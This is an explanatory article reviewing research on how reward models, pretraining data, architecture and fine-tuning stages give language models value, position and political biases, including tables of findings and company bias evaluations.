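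A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the difference more systematically. It used psychologists' lists of words about agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships with others, such as "family" and "friendship"). Ten leading reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

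Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The groups' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.40 to 0.43). If you picked one ranking at random from each group, the one from the group with the higher average would be higher roughly 61% of the time.

The Llama-based models preferred agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models, and five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models.

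When the question was about the worst thing instead of the best, the pattern reversed, and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. This is a useful check, because a reward model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would score the same words highly for both questions. Some results for other values fail this check. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did for both questions, which is hard to read as approval of authority.

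Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that most of their ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are common in English, and they suspect that this comes from pretraining. If so, raters aren't the only possible reason that reward models score conventional text higher.

### Did the difference begin in pretraining?

Public reward models usually start from an assistant version of Llama or Gemma, which its developer has already fine-tuned and trained on feedback. Meta's and Google's raters could therefore have caused the split between freedom and love.

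To check this, Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each word as an answer. The assistant and base versions both showed the same split as the reward models, even though the base versions hadn't been through either company's preference training. This is good evidence that the split began in pretraining, but it doesn't show what in pretraining caused it.

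They also used the formula for the best possible assistant in reverse. Given any two language models, you can work out what reward would turn the first into the second, up to a constant and a scale. For each answer, it is the logarithm of the second model's probability divided by the first's. Very rare tokens can produce huge ratios, so the researchers multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

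score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the answer's probability under the first model and q is its probability under the second. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure identified all ten. They also applied it to the change from Gemma's smallest assistant to Llama's 3B assistant. Of the roughly 85,500 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark.

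"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama assistants, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so the pattern isn't limited to small models.

### Can more feedback remove it?

The most direct evidence comes from Christian and colleagues, who trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma assistants, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same until the end.

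They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback. The choice of collection made little difference, but more data shrank the gap between Llama and Gemma. Mitigating the gap seemed to require about 100,000 comparisons, which is realistic, since both Anthropic's HH dataset and Meta's Community Alignment are larger than that.

Other differences were more persistent. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its difference from the others didn't narrow at all during training on Skywork, and remained after training on more than 100,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. A large gap also remained between public Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that team's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability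 to generate text, and may preserve its leanings too.

The researchers conclude, in effect, that pretraining creates value biases that preference training "cannot readily" overcome. The Qwen result fits that conclusion better than the Llama and Gemma result, where an ordinary amount of preference data overcame most of the bias. The training runs covered only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, one question with one-word answers, and two kinds of value. They used a method that trains a small set of added parameters, which might leave more of the original model intact than full training would. Neither preference dataset was designed to teach anything about freedom or love.

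Nobody in this study trained an assistant with the reward models, but the formula gives an estimate of the possible effect. Suppose that raters and the starting model are both evenly split between "freedom" and "love". An accurate reward model would leave the assistant evenly split too. If the reward model instead inherits a lean of 0.2 towards "freedom", then at β = 0.1 the assistant will answer "freedom" about 88% of the time. The lean would first appear in the assistant during preference optimization, so someone comparing the assistant before and after that stage could easily blame the raters.

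### Does the base model matter more than later training?

Researchers who keep the feedback fixed and change the base model can show that model bias exists, but not that it is larger than rater bias. To find out which is larger, they also have to change the feedback and compare the effects.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses white lies to estimate how much weight a model gives to being informative, to making the listener feel good, and to appearing to be a certain kind of speaker. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model is told how many stars out of five the expert would really give it, then chooses what the expert would say from eight options. A kind but fairly honest expert might call a one-star cake "not amazing". The researchers estimated the weights from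 many such choices.

Researchers trained eight models, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1), two feedback datasets (HH and UltraFeedback) and two methods (DPO and PPO). Models trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels are synthetic, gave more weight to being informative, while those trained on HH, whose labels come from people, gave more to the listener's feelings. But Qwen stayed more informative than Llama with either dataset. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, and the two models generally didn't converge afterwards.

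The setup somewhat limited how much effect the feedback could show. Both starting models were already finished assistants, and the preference training made only one pass through the data. All the PPO runs also used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose training data included parts of both datasets, so changing the dataset didn't fully change whose preferences the assistant learned. ArmoRM was built on Llama 3, so it may have added its own bias. One measure did converge across all four PPO models, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker seemed to want to project.

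Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped training data between models to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. They measured 32 biases, each on a scale from −1 to 1. To test anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The model got a positive score if mentioning 74% raised its answer.

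The two base models were OLMo-7B, normally paired with the Tulu-2 instruction data, and T5-11B, normally paired with Flan. The researchers trained each model on both datasets, a procedure they call cross-tuning. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, because chance differences in training, such as the order of the examples, can also change a model's biases.

They then treated each model's 32 scores as its bias profile and checked whether the profiles grouped better by base model or by instruction data. Their main measure was the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and around 0 for overlapping groups. The table also gives the average distance between two models' profiles.

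| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The base model clearly mattered more, but its score of 0.104 is still low. Two models with the same base were only about 11% closer than two models with different bases. For models with the same instruction data, the figure was about 4%. When the researchers compared answers scenario by scenario instead of averaging them for each bias, the grouping by instruction data also became statistically significant, though it remained weaker than the grouping by base model.

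Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had made also grouped by base model rather than by instruction data, which was either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. These models weren't trained under controlled conditions, but they show that the finding doesn't depend on OLMo and T5 or on the less compute-intensive form of training that Itzhak and colleagues used.

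This experiment swapped the instruction data but didn't vary the raters. The result therefore suggests that demonstrations shape cognitive biases less than pretraining does, but it can't show whether the same is true of rater feedback. Cognitive biases may also behave differently from political opinions or flattery.

Biases "planted in pretraining" may not be visible in the base model. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. Both base models scored close to zero on valid arguments. After training on its usual instruction data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the data, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model. They infer that pretraining leaves a latent tendency, which later training brings out. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found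 that in models that follow misleading cues, alignment training amplified a weak internal signal from the base model three- to fivefold. A bias that first appears during fine-tuning could therefore still get its direction from pretraining.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2) on eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, using SFT alone or SFT followed by other methods.

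On questions the training had covered, all three models moved towards whichever group supplied more of the answers, and usually exaggerated its majority. After SFT on different mixtures, copies of Llama gave the Democrats' answer from 0% to 99% of the time, counting only answers that matched one group or the other. The training method affected the amount of exaggeration more than the base model did. Training can evidently override a base model's opinions if it addresses them directly. On questions the training hadn't covered, the models moved in the same direction but less far.

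Liu and colleagues took copies of Llama that already leaned one way and trained them with DPO on equal numbers of answers from each group. The copies stayed close to where they had started, as the formula predicts for evenly split raters. DPO needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing group to bring a strongly partisan copy back to the middle, but a second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed the lean. These leans came from earlier SFT instead of pretraining, so leans from pretraining might be easier or harder to remove.

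These findings can be reconciled by looking at what the feedback covered. Liu's team repeatedly trained models on the opinions it later tested, while Skywork's comparisons probably had little to do with whether freedom is greater than love. A base model's leanings probably persist most on subjects the feedback rarely covers. A developer can collect more feedback on such a subject, but must first know about the skew.

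### Can the architecture itself cause bias?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of architecture, because Llama and Gemma, like OLMo and T5, differ in their training text as well as their design. To separate these factors, researchers can examine a network before training, or train it on data known to be free of the bias in question. They have done both for position bias, a tendency to give some parts of a prompt more weight because of where they appear.

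Position bias matters in practice because language models often use information poorly when it is in the middle of a long prompt. They do better when the relevant passage is near the beginning or the end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle".

One cause is the causal mask, which lets the network use earlier tokens but not later ones when it processes a token. In an untrained network that gives equal weight to every token it can use, the first layer of a three-token prompt leaves the first token unchanged, makes the second an average of the first two, and makes the third an average of all three. In the second layer, the third token again averages all three, but the second and third already contain some of the first, so the first token's share of the third rises from one third to 61%.

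Real networks also have residual connections, which carry each token's previous state forward and add it to the new result. They give the last token a direct route to the output. If the old state and the new average get equal weight in each layer, the shares change as follows:

| Influence on the output after two layers | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
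| Causal mask and residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The second row already has the U shape of "lost in the middle", and the network hasn't learned anything yet.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives this pattern for networks of any depth and confirms it in untrained versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network, the most influential positions had about 100 times the influence of the least influential. Removing RoPE, a common method of encoding word order that many people blame for the problem, hardly changed the pattern. The bias remained after normal pretraining, with a ratio of about 1,000. These ratios measure influence on the output, not accuracy, so a trained model may still find a fact in the middle of a prompt.

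In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to find a matching item placed at random in a list. The networks still favoured items near the start, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Position encodings that weaken the link between distant tokens reduced this bias. Since no position was more useful than another in the training data, the networks' design must have caused the bias.

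Researchers disagree about how much of the full U shape comes from design. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the full U shape appeared only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it mainly to the tasks that models learn, some of which require information from the whole prompt and others mostly from the end, although design can strengthen or weaken the effect. The theory in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) closely matches the measured influence of tokens across 30 combinations of models and datasets. But Chowdhury points out that it relies on values measured in trained networks, so it can't separate the effects of design from those of learning. The safest conclusion is that design creates a bias towards certain positions, which training data can then reinforce.

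The same reasoning doesn't extend to opinions. A network's design treats first and last positions differently, but "freedom" and "love" both start as random numbers. If you swapped the two words everywhere in the training text, the same network would learn the opposite preference. The same is true of "Democrat" and "Republican". The tokenizer is a partial exception, because it may keep one word whole and split another, which could make one easier to learn. Although the direction of a lean has to come from the data, design may also affect how strongly a model picks it up, which might be why the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" grew with model size.

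Position bias can still look like an opinion. Suppose a user pastes in ten reviews of a restaurant and asks for a summary, and only the fifth contains a complaint. An assistant that neglects the middle of the prompt may write a summary that is too favourable, even if it has no tendency to flatter restaurants. If the complaint appears in the summary after the user moves it to the top, its position caused the omission.

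## Where does the political lean of assistants come from?

Fridman's example of a biased answer was that ChatGPT had written more in praise of Joe Biden than of Donald Trump. Researchers have since given many assistants political tests, and most score left of centre. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political quizzes to 24 assistants. They scored to the left on most of the quizzes, though one, the Nolan Test, placed most of them in the centre. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models played roles in political scenarios over several turns. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal), seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

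Different companies built these assistants and presumably hired different raters. Either those raters leaned the same way, or the lean comes from something the companies share, such as web text, similar guidelines or training data written by each other's models.

### Did feedback move models to the left?

The main evidence for blaming raters comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of Americans in a given group who chose it, and scored the similarity, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The score accounts for the order of the options, so when people say "a great deal", a model that favours "a fair amount" scores higher than one that favours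 "not at all".

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes. The answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. The table compares a base and a tuned model from each company.

| Model | Similarity to conservatives | Similarity to liberals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI base (davinci) | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
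| OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | 0.683 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
| AI21 base (j1-grande) | 0.800 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| AI21 tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) | 0.780 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

OpenAI's tuned model resembled both liberals and conservatives less than the base model did, but it had moved further from conservatives. On most questions it gave one option, such as approval of Joe Biden, a probability above 99%, while real liberals disagree with one another. Preference collapse could turn a modest majority among raters into this near unanimity.

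In Santurkar and colleagues' figures, AI21's and OpenAI's tuned models both moved towards liberals relative to conservatives. The change was 0.022 for AI21's model and 0.037 for OpenAI's, although the researchers say that AI21's behaved much like the base models. AI21 may have already tuned j1-grande on instructions, in which case the true change could be larger.

The researchers point out that the groups OpenAI's models resembled match the reported demographics of InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and had degrees. They also warn that this doesn't show that the raters were the cause, because OpenAI hasn't published who rated its commercial models. The match is also loose, because many InstructGPT raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and the opinions of American graduates are a poor guide to theirs. OpenAI had almost no raters over 65, and its tuned models represented that age group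 badly, but so did all the base models, which no rater had influenced.

The shift could also have come from the demonstrations instead of the ratings.

### Are base models neutral or just inconsistent?

If base models were politically neutral, the lean would have to come from later training. Rozado gave the same quizzes to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and they scored close to the centre. But their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of a fake model that picked answers at random.

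About 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, compared with 11% of the assistants'. The base models' usable replies were also hard to interpret. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to one of the quiz's options, and checked a sample by hand. In that sample, Rozado and GPT-3.5 chose the same option for 93% of the assistants' replies but only 56% of the base models'. Rozado calls the base-model results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive".

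A base model continues a text, and a quiz question could come from many kinds of text. If the question is whether the government should raise taxes on the rich, the model may write another quiz question, repeat the options, or answer like a columnist on one attempt and like an angry commenter on the next. A quiz adds up the answers, so contradictory ones cancel out and the total is near the centre, as it would be for someone with consistently moderate views.

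Suppose a base model picks the left-wing option 70% of the time when it responds to a question's content, but three-quarters of its answers are effectively random. Overall, it will pick the left-wing option 55% of the time (0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 50%). Now suppose SFT on demonstrations about cooking and arithmetic teaches it to respond to the content every time. It will then pick the left-wing option 70% of the time, and a researcher who compares the two versions will find a shift to the left that neither political demonstrations nor raters caused.

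Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tried to make the comparison more reliable. They put 89 political statements to 11 base and tuned models, with 30 combinations of wording and instructions, and collected 88,110 answers. They also had GPT-4 rewrite each statement to express the opposite view. A model that agreed with both versions scored zero, because its answers contradicted each other.

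The tuned models were generally further left than the base models, although the scores often changed with the wording. For some models, including GPT-3.5, the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, showed a stronger lean than questions from academic surveys. Reversing the statements keeps a tendency to agree from being mistaken for an ideology, but it doesn't reveal what lean an inconsistent base model might have. The result is therefore better evidence that tuned models express a left-wing lean than that tuning created it.

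Other methods give different results. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found no systematic political lean in the models it tested, except GPT-3.5. It also found cases where instruction tuning reversed a model's position on a single question, a change that an average over many questions could hide.

Tuning may also make a model's political lean harder to measure. In Weeber, Hinz and colleagues' *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), people and 11 models judged fictional people whose nationality, religion, job and other details varied. The human participants were biased against people from predominantly Muslim countries, but some models rated people from Syria more favourably than people from Poland. Models still showed negative biases towards marginalised groups in less explicit tests. The researchers suspect that mentioning such a group triggers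 socially desirable answers learned after pretraining. Political quizzes also use direct questions about sensitive subjects, so part of the lean they measure may be this learned caution, which might not appear when the same assistant summarises a news story.

### How political is the training text?

Researchers can also examine training data instead of testing base models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the training data of three open models and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

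| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO data | OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

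The classifier probably didn't create the imbalance. On human-labelled news articles, it missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so it may have undercounted left-leaning text. The researchers also counted articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets in three of the pretraining corpora, and found an imbalance in the same direction.

They then compared the positions in the text with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. The models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with 72 versions of each statement and 30 answers to each version. The average correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data was 0.88. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, although its positions were weaker and weren't statistically significant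 on two issues.

The left lean predates any demonstrations or ratings, which supports the view that it comes from pretraining. But the SFT data are far more lopsided, which supports blaming later training. About 86% of their political documents lean left, compared with 64% in Dolma 3, and they take a significantly stronger position than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues. If models exaggerate the majority opinion in such data, as they did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the SFT data could turn a faint lean in the base model into a strong one.

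The correlation can't settle the argument, because it is based on only eight issues and most of the comparisons involve versions of one model, OLMo 3. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66 and wasn't statistically significant. The pretraining corpora are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own.

Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the positions are. If later training doubled the strength of every position the base model held, the correlation with the pretraining text would stay the same, so a high correlation doesn't show that later training did little. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish that changing the data would change the models. Showing that would require training copies of a model on corpora with different political balances.

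Even if later training is responsible, these figures aren't clear evidence that raters are the source. The most lopsided dataset consists of demonstrations, not ratings. For DPO, the effect depends on which answer won each comparison. If both answers in a pair lean left, the pair adds two left-leaning texts to the count but does little to move the model left. The ratio of 4.46 doesn't measure how often left-leaning answers beat right-leaning ones.

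*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared models' views on US Supreme Court cases with views in their training data and among the public. According to Ceron and colleagues, the models' views correlated strongly with those in the training data but not significantly with those in the data used after pretraining. This slightly favours the pretraining explanation, but all the models had been through later training, and the lack of a significant correlation doesn't prove that later training had no effect.

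### Can a model lean left without political feedback?

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for political lean. GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three public reward models, trained on common preference datasets, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

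The raters could have caused this, so the researchers trained new reward models without any preference data. They trained three Pythia base models on each of four datasets of true and false statements, on subjects such as school science and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the few examples with political content. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left. A reward model can evidently acquire a left-wing lean without learning raters' political preferences.

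The models may have favoured the left on climate change because the left-leaning statements were more often true. But they also clearly favoured the left on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and they favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty. The researchers also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements happened to share words or phrases, such as negations. A simple model of word sequences reproduced the lean on only one of the four datasets.

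Pretraining remains a plausible source. Pythia's pretraining corpus, the Pile, had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among the corpora that Ceron and colleagues measured. If careful factual writing and left-leaning opinion often appear in the same kinds of sources, a model might associate the two, and training it to reward one would also raise its scores for the other. In that case, raters who cared only about accuracy could move an assistant to the left. Nobody has tested this by repeating the experiment on base models whose pretraining data had a different political balance. GPT-3.5, which leans left in most tests, may also have written more convincing statements for the left than for the right.

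Assistants can also acquire a political lean from other assistants' answers. Rozado suggested that developers who trained their models on ChatGPT's answers might have copied its politics, but doubted that this could explain the lean of every assistant. Liu and colleagues have since trained smaller models on the answers of models that leaned towards one group, using only tasks with no explicit opinion questions, and the smaller models picked up the lean. A company's assistant could therefore acquire a lean from another company's model even if the demonstrations it was trained on contained nothing political.

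### Do harmlessness and honesty require a left-wing lean?

Developers commonly say that they train assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that any system trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, so researchers who treat the lean as a fault are arguing against the training itself. The argument has four main premises:

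- Training for harmlessness discourages hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are especially important to the left.
- Training for honesty makes a model follow expert consensus, which people on the far right more often reject on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.
- Conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and developers' guidelines don't tell models to honour these.
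- A model can't be neutral about harm without becoming indifferent to it.

By this argument, companies with different raters might still produce similar assistants. If they all tell raters to reject demeaning answers and false claims, a conservative rater who follows the rules will make many of the same choices as a liberal one. Recruiting more conservative raters therefore wouldn't remove the lean.

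The third premise weakens the claim that the lean is inevitable. If developers have left out loyalty and authority, they could add them, so the lean would depend on their choice of guidelines. Hagendorff acknowledges that a right-wing version of alignment might emphasise such values, but says that developers don't consider them. This supports the narrower conclusion that the guidelines companies use now favour the left.

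People also disagree about what counts as harm. Opponents of abortion think it kills a child, and supporters think banning it harms women. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle which side is right, so whoever interprets it has to make a political judgement. Similarly, an honest model has to report the evidence on climate change, but it doesn't have to support a particular carbon tax. Hagendorff cites the study by Fulay and colleagues as evidence that truthfulness pushes models left, but the reward models in that study leaned left on unions and right on the death penalty, which factual accuracy alone can't explain.

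Hagendorff also cites research linking left-wing governments with lower inequality and better public health. At most, that research is a reason to prefer left-wing policies. It doesn't show that training a model to avoid insults will make it support those policies.

The argument also assumes that the lean appears after pretraining, citing Rozado, who called the base-model results inconclusive, and Faulborn and colleagues. But the OLMo 3 base model leaned left before its developers trained it to be harmless. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a preference for harmless options through the training of a larger model in the same family, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The preference stayed flat from the base model through SFT and jumped at the DPO stage. A related model trained to reason went through the same stages but never acquired the preference, probably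 because its DPO data ranked the quality of reasoning instead of an assistant's conduct.

In this family, the left-wing direction of the lean seems to come before the preference for harmlessness. But the two results come from models of different sizes, and harmlessness training may still have strengthened the lean. A direct test would train copies of one model with different definitions of harm and then measure their political lean.

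### How do companies measure lean, and how easily can they change it?

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish their own political tests, which examine how an assistant treats a subject more than which side it would vote for. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

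- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it with charged language
- giving political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering one side more fully without being asked to
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than its earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. It estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. These scores measure the amount of bias but not its direction. Strongly charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones, which could reflect a left-wing lean, a greater readiness to agree with liberal users, or differences in how provocative the questions were. OpenAI also used its own model as the grader, though it says it checked the grader against reference answers.

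Anthropic measures even-handedness by giving a model paired requests from opposite sides. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that a model would score poorly if it wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other. Peterson's complaint about the texts on Biden and Trump is similar. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

The grader affects these results too. A Claude model was the main grader for the 2025 version of the test, described in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that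 Anthropic acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

A model can help both sides equally and still lean toward one. Claude scored about 25 points to the left in *PoliticsBench*, where models had to act in political scenarios. The companies' tests are more relevant when someone asks for an essay or an explanation, while role-play and quizzes are more relevant when the assistant has to make a choice itself.

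A single left-right score can also hide some political leanings. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), Osman, Kutlu and colleagues tested nine models on 4,600 social media posts by government and opposition politicians in 23 countries. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party, a pattern that doesn't fit neatly on an American left-right scale.

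In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two coauthors asked Americans to judge the slant of assistants' answers. Users overwhelmingly saw several popular models as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw them this way, so the result is hard to dismiss as a complaint from one party. However, an accurate answer about climate change may look slanted to someone who rejects the science, so perceived slant doesn't show that an answer is inaccurate.

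A small change to the prompt made many of the models in Hall's study more neutral, and users trusted those answers more. The language of a question can also have a large effect. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) tested eight assistants on the Political Compass Test in seven languages. All eight leaned left in English. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4.1-mini's economic score was about half a point further right in Czech than in English, although the model's raters and pretraining text were the same in both tests.

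Retraining can move a model further. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 passages, totaling only 6.8 million tokens, from conservative magazines and authors and from synthetic answers. The retrained model scored on the right in the same quizzes. Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding answers that show chosen traits, including even-handedness, and also adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on its website.

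None of these changes required different raters or a new base model. Their success is weak evidence about where the lean came from, because an instruction to be neutral can offset a lean from any source. How well an instruction works may still depend on earlier training. When Liu and colleagues tried to change the answers of finished models without retraining them, one method, Override, flipped 58% of answers from models that had stayed balanced through two stages of training, but only 2% from models that had leaned Republican after both.

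## How much of today's training still comes from human rankings?

Human raters can be the main source of an assistant's bias only if the training stage they influence shapes much of its behavior and people still do the rating. Neither is a safe assumption in 2026. In several of the experiments on sycophancy and political lean, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and in others a language model replaced the human raters.

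### Which stage sets an assistant's opinions?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models' opinions through training by testing copies saved along the way. They started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 subjects, adapted from prompts by PRISM's participants. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the subject, opposing it or staying neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

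Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the answers quickly, and the changes depended on the dataset. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and a chatbot, mostly OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Training on it raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was near its peak after 9% of the training. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. Training on it left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points.

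The models reproduced the stances in their training data. Of the WildChat examples related to the 550 questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. The makers of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions. "Supportive" means in favor of whatever the question is about, whether that is the death penalty or action on climate change, so it doesn't mean left-wing. A model that tends to approve of whatever the user brings up would also score as supportive.

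Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on UltraFeedback or HH, using PPO, DPO or SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. They report "minimal to no value drift", which is too strong for some of their figures. On the three subjects they tabulate for UltraFeedback, DPO shifted no stance by more than 13 points, but PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points and SimPO raised it by 27. Both are bigger than the 15-point rise in support for immigration after SFT on Alpaca. A fairer summary is that preference optimization usually changed opinions less than SFT on WildChat did. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The rate for PPO and SimPO was a fortieth of the rate for SFT.

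The researchers attributed the small changes to the answers being compared. In most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in things like length and tone. People had labelled HH and a language model had labelled UltraFeedback, so replacing one kind of judge with the other wouldn't have helped. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with PRISM's original answers, which gave even a strongly opinionated judge little basis for choosing between them.

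### What if the answers do disagree?

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against it. They trained some model copies to prefer the answers for the position and others to prefer the answers against it. The table shows their results for the small Llama model, averaged over the 11 subjects. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of answers that take the preferred side.

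| SFT data | Preferred side | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Supportive | 0 | +42 |
| WildChat | Opposing | +5 | +49 |
| Alpaca | Supportive | +5 | +11 |
| Alpaca | Opposing | +36 | +27 |

In the models that had learned from WildChat, PPO did almost nothing and DPO changed a great deal. The researchers conclude that PPO largely preserves the opinions set by SFT, and they credit its KL penalty. But PPO moved the Alpaca model by 36 points, more than DPO did, with the same penalty. (The paper prints identical changes for the Alpaca versions of Llama and Qwen, so one set is presumably a copying mistake, and the last two rows may really belong to Qwen.)

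The lack of neutral answers in the constructed pairs may be a better explanation. Each pair had one answer for and one against, so the reward model never learned how a neutral answer compares with either. A WildChat model mostly gives neutral answers, and PPO can only reward or penalise what the model writes. The Alpaca model often wrote supportive answers, to which a reward model trained to prefer the opposing side could give low scores. The comparison between methods is also uneven, since DPO's learning rate was 20 times PPO's.

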